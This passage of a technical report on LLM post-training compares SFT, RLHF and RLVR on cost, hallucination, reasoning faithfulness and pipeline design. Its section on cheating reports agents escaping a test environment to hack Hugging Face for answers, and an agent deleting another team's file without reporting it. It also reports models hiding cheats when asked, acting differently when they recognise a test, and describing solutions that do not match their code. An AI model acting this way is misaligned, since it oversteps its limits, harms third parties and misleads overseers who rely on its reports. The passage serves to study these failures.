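Wen and colleagues similarly found that, after training, incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while incorrect programs from the starting model typically failed the first one. When they rewarded true correctness instead, which for programs means passing every test, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. However, training cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was harder to check.

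A rising reward is therefore no proof of progress, as with the vision-language models whose accuracy fell while their training reward rose.

### Cheating by current models

By 2026 agents could also attack the checker or its surroundings. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find the answers to a security evaluation. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on security tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes beyond the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to search the records for such actions, and because the model may miss some, AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

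The security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its test runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

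These rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that reported more of the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
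| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Comparisons between companies' models don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the companies use different base models, data, rewards and safeguards, and all of them mix the methods. Google's models alone range from 8 to 63 per cent, so knowing who developed a model doesn't reliably predict its result.

Low cheating rates may also partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. This was a quick study of one artificial environment.

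Catching a cheat does not always stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent cheated, and 34 per cent of agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. These agents were not in training, but the result is a reason to remove cheats from shared records instead of only marking them as rejected.

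Removing them from training matters too. InternetUA also reports an August 2026 Anthropic finding that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Why guessing pays

The usual RLVR reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.1, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

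When a wrong guess and an admission of ignorance earn the same reward, GRPO can train a model to guess. In a group of four responses with one right guess, one wrong guess and two admissions of ignorance, the right guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. The two guesses average +0.58, so training makes guessing more likely and admitting ignorance less likely. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues report in their survey that reinforcement learning makes models less willing to abstain, even when a question has no answer.

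A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs λ and an admission scores 0, a model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − λ(1 − *p*) from a guess:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Guessing raises the model's expected score only when *p*, its chance of being right, is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50 per cent when the penalty λ is 1 and 75 per cent when it is 3, so the developer can use the penalty to choose how sure the model should be before it answers.

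Reinforcement learning can reward a model for admitting ignorance only if the model sometimes does so. A model that always guesses may first need SFT on examples that admit ignorance. Too high a penalty for wrong answers could also teach the model to refuse questions it would probably get right.

### Overlong reasoning and faulty steps

A reward for the final answer alone also doesn't penalize length, so a correct response of 5,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 500. The length bias in the usual GRPO formula can make wrong answers even longer. Hu and colleagues describe models that generate tens or even hundreds of times more text than ordinary models on easy problems, with very little gain. Across many studies, accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, levels off and then falls. When a question lacks a necessary premise, models often identify the gap early but keep generating guesses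 about what the user meant.

A small penalty per token lowers the reward for longer responses. At 0.00001 per token, the longer response above loses 0.045 more than the shorter one, so the extra reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 4.5 percentage points. The right penalty depends on the task, and *Nemotron-Cascade* showed that shortening a model's reasoning can lower its scores.

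Rewarding only the answer can also reinforce faulty steps. A solution with two sign errors that cancel earns full reward, and GRPO reinforces both errors. Hu and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models reached correct answers after invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and in which training on corrupted reasoning did not greatly reduce accuracy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the steps are sound. Step labels and process reward models address this problem directly, but they bring back the risks of a learned reward.

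### Which pipeline hallucinates most?

A *hallucination* is a plausible statement that the model has made up. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models from three kinds of pipeline with their non-reasoning counterparts. They used two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, without letting the models look anything up. Here are seven of their twelve comparisons, as percentages of correct answers:

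| Pipeline | Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT and RL | Qwen3-32B | Same model, reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT and RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | Its base model | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Its base model | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
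| SFT only | Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 | Qwen2.5-32B base | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B distilled from R1 | Llama-3.1-8B base | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models trained with both methods improved on both tests, while those trained with only one method mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues found that many of the errors in the single-method models came from repeating the same flawed idea in different words or giving a final answer that did not match the reasoning. The mismatched answers were especially common in models trained with RL alone. Training with a single method also damaged calibration, as GPT-4's post-training had done.

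The comparison does not show that combining SFT with RL prevents hallucination. Three of the four combined models were compared with a model that had already been through ordinary post-training, in one case the same model with its reasoning turned off. Most of the models trained with one method were compared with a base model. The combined models were also flagships, whose developers could afford more data on general knowledge. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because a model that answers "I don't know" more often will get fewer answers right without inventing anything.

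SFT on R1's responses lowered the Qwen2.5-32B base model's score by 2.3 points on SimpleQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. RL alone, starting from the same base model, lowered the scores by 3.8 and 5.6 points. R1's responses included general material, so the training data may explain why SFT lowered the scores less.

Other studies contradict the ranking. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), Li and Ng found sharply higher hallucination rates on three other tests after either large-scale RL or SFT on long chains of thought. They traced most errors in 200 sampled responses to incorrect reasoning steps, and propose rewarding factual steps as well as the final answer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) tested models that read images. On four perception tests, the original Qwen2.5-VL did best, versions trained with RL alone came next, and those trained with SFT and then RL did worst. In one example,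 the reasoning model relied increasingly on common associations in language and overlooked what was in the picture.

The ranking of the pipelines therefore depends on the test and the models. The studies agree more on the cause, which is that training that rewards only final answers in mathematics and code gives a model little incentive to be factually accurate. Developers need to test factual accuracy separately, because it can fall while mathematics scores rise.

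### Does the chain of thought show what drove the answer?

A chain of thought can be *legible* (people can read it) without being *faithful* (it reflects what actually led to the answer). Legibility is easier to restore, as DeepSeek's remedies for R1-Zero's language mixing showed.

None of the three methods directly trains a model to give explanations that are faithful to how it reaches its answers. SFT trains a student to reproduce another model's explanations, even if the student reaches its own answer differently. RLHF rewards explanations that people like, and RLVR rewards correct answers regardless of the explanation.

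Researchers usually measure faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. For example, if hints change the answers to 40 questions and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 12 of them, the faithfulness score is 30 per cent.

Anthropic researchers ran tests of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Hu and colleagues, that study and others found that reasoning models often fail to mention cues that influenced their answers, though they are more faithful than models that don't reason at length. Models also sometimes gave contradictory answers to related questions and justified each one coherently.

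A chain of thought seems to reveal cheating more reliably on some tasks than on others. Models often write down their plan when a cheat takes several steps, but they frequently use simple cheats without mentioning them. Rewarding a chain of thought for looking good can make it less informative.

The 2026 results are more about what models report about their work than about their chain of thought. According to Constantin, most of the five models that cheated in AISI's tests would not admit it when asked. In peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did.

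Some developers now try to train models to mention the cues that influence them. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity can be a more reliable guide to its state than its written reasoning. People can also check an agent's work directly. At first peralice believed Fable's descriptions and suspected a bug in the automatic graders, but a closer look showed that the descriptions didn't match the code.

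## What does each method cost, and how are the three combined in 2026?

SFT needs worked solutions, RLHF needs judgements about which responses people prefer, and RLVR needs tasks whose results a program can check. People wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, but developers of reasoning models now have other models write most of the solutions. For example, Reflection AI used an earlier version of Beam, its open-weight model with 501 billion weights, to write the solutions for Beam's SFT (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A team pays for a solution only once, since it can reuse the solution in later passes and for other models.

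Models now supply many of the preference judgements too. In Beam's conversation training, a judge model compared each response with a fixed response from another model and chose one of five grades. Scoring each response separately worked less well, because the scores in a group covered only about a quarter of the possible range. Reflection AI still needed people to check the automatic evaluation, which predicted that Beam would win 56.5 per cent of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open model. Human raters preferred Beam in 56.3 per cent.

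Checkable tasks take the most preparation. Reflection AI collected several million and kept nearly one million. To make a task from a real software change, an agent rebuilt the software as it was before the change and wrote a test that had to fail on the old version and pass on the new one. Other agents then looked for tests that required something missing from the task description or that a wrong solution could pass.

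The company kept a terminal task only if the reference solution succeeded in all five runs and a script that did nothing failed in all five. It also had another agent try to cheat, and discarded every task on which the cheating worked. The model still found new ways to cheat during training, so the company had to keep updating the instructions for the judge that reviewed the model's solutions.

### Why sampling dominates the cost of RL

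A developer can reuse stored solutions for SFT, but RL needs fresh responses from the current policy, usually several per question. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the difference. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 46,000 mathematics problems, using one R1 solution per problem for SFT and eight sampled responses per problem for RL. The model's responses averaged about 5,000 tokens at the start of RL and about 3,700 by the end.

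The estimate assumes that R1's solutions average 5,000 tokens and the RL responses 4,350, the midpoint of that range. It also uses the rules of thumb that training on a token takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and generating one takes about two. It leaves out the prompts, the checker and the extra computation for attention over long texts.

| | One pass of SFT | One pass of RL |
|---|---|---|
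| Responses | 46,000 | 368,000 |
| Tokens generated during training | 0 | 1.6 billion |
| Tokens trained on | 230 million | 1.6 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ |

RL therefore takes about nine times as much arithmetic as SFT for one pass over the same problems. SFT needs less compute here partly because R1 had already written the solutions. R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so writing 230 million tokens would have taken about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than the SFT did.

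Generation accounts for only a quarter of RL's arithmetic in this estimate, but it can use most of the hardware. At full capacity, Beam's RL used 10,496 GPUs: 8,576 (82 per cent) generated responses and 1,920 updated the weights. During training, a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, but a model has to generate them one at a time. Each new token requires another read of the weights from memory, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

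Some responses also take far longer than others, especially when the model uses tools. Beam's median response took about 12 minutes, but about 2 per cent took more than an hour. If a training step had to wait for 256 such responses, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one took over an hour.

Developers avoid these waits with *asynchronous* training, in which generation continues while the trainer works on the responses that are ready. Prime Intellect, which trained the open model INTELLECT-3, calls this the only practical way to scale RL efficiently to long agentic tasks. Asynchronous training makes the data slightly off-policy. On average, the tokens used to train Beam came from a policy five updates old.

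RLHF with PPO has the same sampling cost, plus the cost of running the reward model, while DPO avoids both.

### RL now often costs more than pre-training

Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture, says that RL now uses more compute than pre-training on balance. The lecture compares the two for three models:

| Model | Pre-training, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pre-training |
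|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 400% |

The last row is partly an estimate because the developer, Thinking Machines, did not say how many GPUs it used for pre-training. For Beam, Reflection AI reports that pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs and RL took four weeks on about 10,500. The 7.1 million figure assumes that all 10,500 ran the whole time. The true total may be lower, because the company describes 10,500 as the capacity its RL jobs reached.

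The number of responses is also uncertain. The abstract of the Beam report gives more than 100 million for the RL run, but the infrastructure section gives more than 80 million for the production jobs. The total reaches 100 million only with trial runs and the later distillation stage included. With 80 million responses, the run would have taken about five GPU-minutes per response.

Lambert warns that RL's share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours, because sampling takes up so much of the time. Three models are also a small sample. For the largest companies, the lecture cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that post-training and RL rose from 5 to 55 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67 to 7 per cent.

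### From one sequence to several specialists

DeepSeek trained R1 in one sequence of stages, but many developers now train several specialist models and combine them. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace this change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialists with RL, used SFT on their responses to combine their skills in one model, and then trained that model with GRPO on a mixture of tasks.

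In January 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the responses and the specialist in each subject supplies the target probabilities. DeepSeek used it for V4 in April with more than ten specialists, and NVIDIA used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, in two rounds.

The method is meant to solve one problem with joint RL and another with plain SFT. According to Lambert and Timbers, a single RL run on mathematics, programming and agentic tasks eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others. Training specialists separately avoids this and lets different teams work in parallel.

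SFT trains the student only on text the specialists wrote, so the student sees few examples of how to continue after a mistake no specialist would make. If one in every 1,000 tokens the student writes were such a mistake, more than 99 per cent of its 5,000-token responses would contain at least one. On-policy distillation also provides a target after the student's own mistakes.

#### How such a pipeline runs

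Reflection AI used two teachers for Beam, and its report gives the steps:

1. The company trained each teacher with a short stage of SFT and then RL. The agentic teacher learned from tasks such as mathematics, programming and tool use, and the alignment teacher learned conversation and safety.
2. The student started from the model as it stood before post-training. It went through SFT on both teachers' training examples and on responses sampled from both teachers.
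3. At each step of distillation, the student wrote eight responses to each of 512 tasks.
4. A program assigned each response to one teacher. The agentic teacher took all the mathematics and programming, the alignment teacher took all the conversation and safety, and each had an even chance of getting an instruction-following task.
5. The chosen teacher processed the response and computed a probability for every possible next token at each position.
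6. The trainer moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. It used no other reward.

For a response of *T* tokens, the loss in the last step is the average reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.31, and its gradient raises the first logit and lowers the second, with a magnitude of 0.43 for each. A response of 5,000 tokens provides 5,000 such corrections.

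Running the teacher takes fairly little compute because it processes a finished response in parallel and generates no text. Sending its probabilities to the trainer is harder because Beam's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. The company instead sent the output of the teacher's last layer, which is about a thirtieth of the size for a model of Beam's shape, and the trainer computed the probabilities from it.

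#### How well the student combines its teachers

Most of the student's scores came close to or exceeded those of the better teacher. A dash marks a teacher that did not supervise that kind of task:

| Test | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
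| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

In the company's experiments, SFT alone did not recover both teachers' abilities, even when the training data included the teachers' responses. This supports adding the on-policy stage, although that stage also gave the student more training. The models reasoned well when a hard problem was placed inside an ordinary conversation, but they sometimes ignored small changes to the instructions, such as a new output format.

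The case against joint RL is weaker, and Beam's agentic teacher provides some evidence against that case. For about a quarter of its RL run, the teacher trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, yet its software-engineering scores held steady. When it then trained only on software engineering, its scores in the other subjects did not fall. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any search tasks.

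Separating checked rewards from preference rewards may matter more. In the company's first attempt at training the alignment teacher, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. With separate teachers, a developer can stop preference training early and continue RL on checkable tasks. But no one seems to have published a comparison of specialists plus distillation with one joint RL run using the same total compute.

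Other pipelines remain in use. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) kept text written by language models out of the pre-training data and taught the model to reason during RL. Lambert and Timbers describe three specialist RL runs, followed by SFT on the specialists' responses to combine them, and then a final RL run. They also list Kimi K2.5, trained with RL on text and images together, and GLM-5, trained with RL first for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, then for general use.

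### Training with SFT and RL at the same time

Instead of running SFT and RL in sequence, some methods apply both in every training step. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, train a model on R1's solutions and on its own responses together. They set the weight of the SFT loss and the weight of the model's own correct responses according to the policy's entropy *H*:

$$w_{\text{SFT}}=0.5\,e^{-H},\qquad w_{\text{correct}}=0.1\,e^{H}$$

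As the model becomes less certain and its entropy rises from 0.1 to 1, the weight on copying R1 falls from 0.45 to 0.18, and the weight on learning from its own successes rises from 0.11 to 0.27.

SRFT also adds R1's solution to the group of sampled responses when it computes advantages. If all eight of the model's own responses are wrong, R1's solution is the only correct one of nine and gets an advantage of +2.83, so the model can still learn from the problem.

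Fu and colleagues reported that their method averaged 59.5 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 54.5 per cent for SFT followed by RL. Similar papers also reported better results than SFT followed by RL, but Limozin and colleagues found that several had compared their methods with badly trained SFT models.

The main cause was a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, programs often split a batch into parts and add up the gradients. When the optimiser ran on the CPU, it received only the first part's gradient, so if a batch of 64 examples was split into eight parts, the model would have learned from only eight examples. A smaller bug, in the OpenRLHF library, weighted the parts of a batch equally even when they had different numbers of tokens. Fixing both raised the average SFT score from 48.3 to 54.0. SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a learning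 rate one-tenth of that used in other papers.

Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected sequence with five single-stage methods, all based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They include LUFFY, which adds R1's solutions to GRPO's groups, and ReLIFT, which alternates RL with SFT on the hardest problems. The team reran both but took SRFT's scores from the SRFT paper.

| Training | Six mathematics tests | Three tests in other subjects | Arithmetic operations |
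|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | not given |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | not given |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | not given |

The short sequence beat LUFFY and ReLIFT on both sets of tests with about half their compute or less. SRFT's compute is unpublished, but it probably used more than the short sequence because it trained for 500 steps with eight responses per problem. It scored 2.4 points lower than the short sequence in mathematics. In other subjects, SRFT outscored even the full sequence, and the comparison does not show why.

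The gap in mathematics was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B. The full sequence averaged 43.7 per cent on five tests, compared with 21.5 per cent for the best single-stage method and 16.2 per cent for SRFT. After SFT, the Llama model began RL with about 60 per cent of the possible reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30 per cent in 500 steps.

The evidence therefore favors the sequence for mathematics, at least in models of this size. Single-stage training might still help after a proper SFT stage, but none of the papers on the five methods reports trying this.

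### Choosing a pipeline

Whether a model needs SFT first depends largely on how often it already solves the tasks. SFT can help a lot when the model saw little mathematics in pre-training, as the Llama results show, but a capable model may gain little or nothing, as the cold-start comparisons showed.

If a stronger model is available, SFT on its solutions is usually the cheapest way to get a large gain. In DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, this kind of SFT clearly beat RLVR alone. A team that can also compute the stronger model's token probabilities can use on-policy distillation, which trained Nemotron-Cascade 2's chat style in fewer steps than RLHF. Without a stronger model, a team can use RL to turn copies of its own model into specialist teachers.

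RLVR suits tasks that have a reliable checker, and the team should fix any gaps in the checker before scaling up training. Where no program can check the result, the team can use preference rewards or a judge with a rubric instead. It then needs a separate measure of quality so that it can stop training before reward hacking sets in, as DeepSeek tried to do with R1.

A team with a small budget can get much of the benefit from a short RL run. In Limozin and colleagues' mathematics tests, 500 steps of RL added 4.8 points to the SFT model's score. The first 50 steps, at a higher learning rate, brought 3.4 of those points.

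Longer training can still improve a model if the budget is large and there are enough new tasks. Beam's score on DeepSWE rose from 35 to 41 per cent in the last fifth of its RL run, when Reflection AI added harder software tasks. Long training on the same problems is less promising, as Yue and colleagues' results showed. It is hard to calculate in advance how much RL will be worth paying for. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) lists scaling laws for RL among the questions researchers have barely explored.
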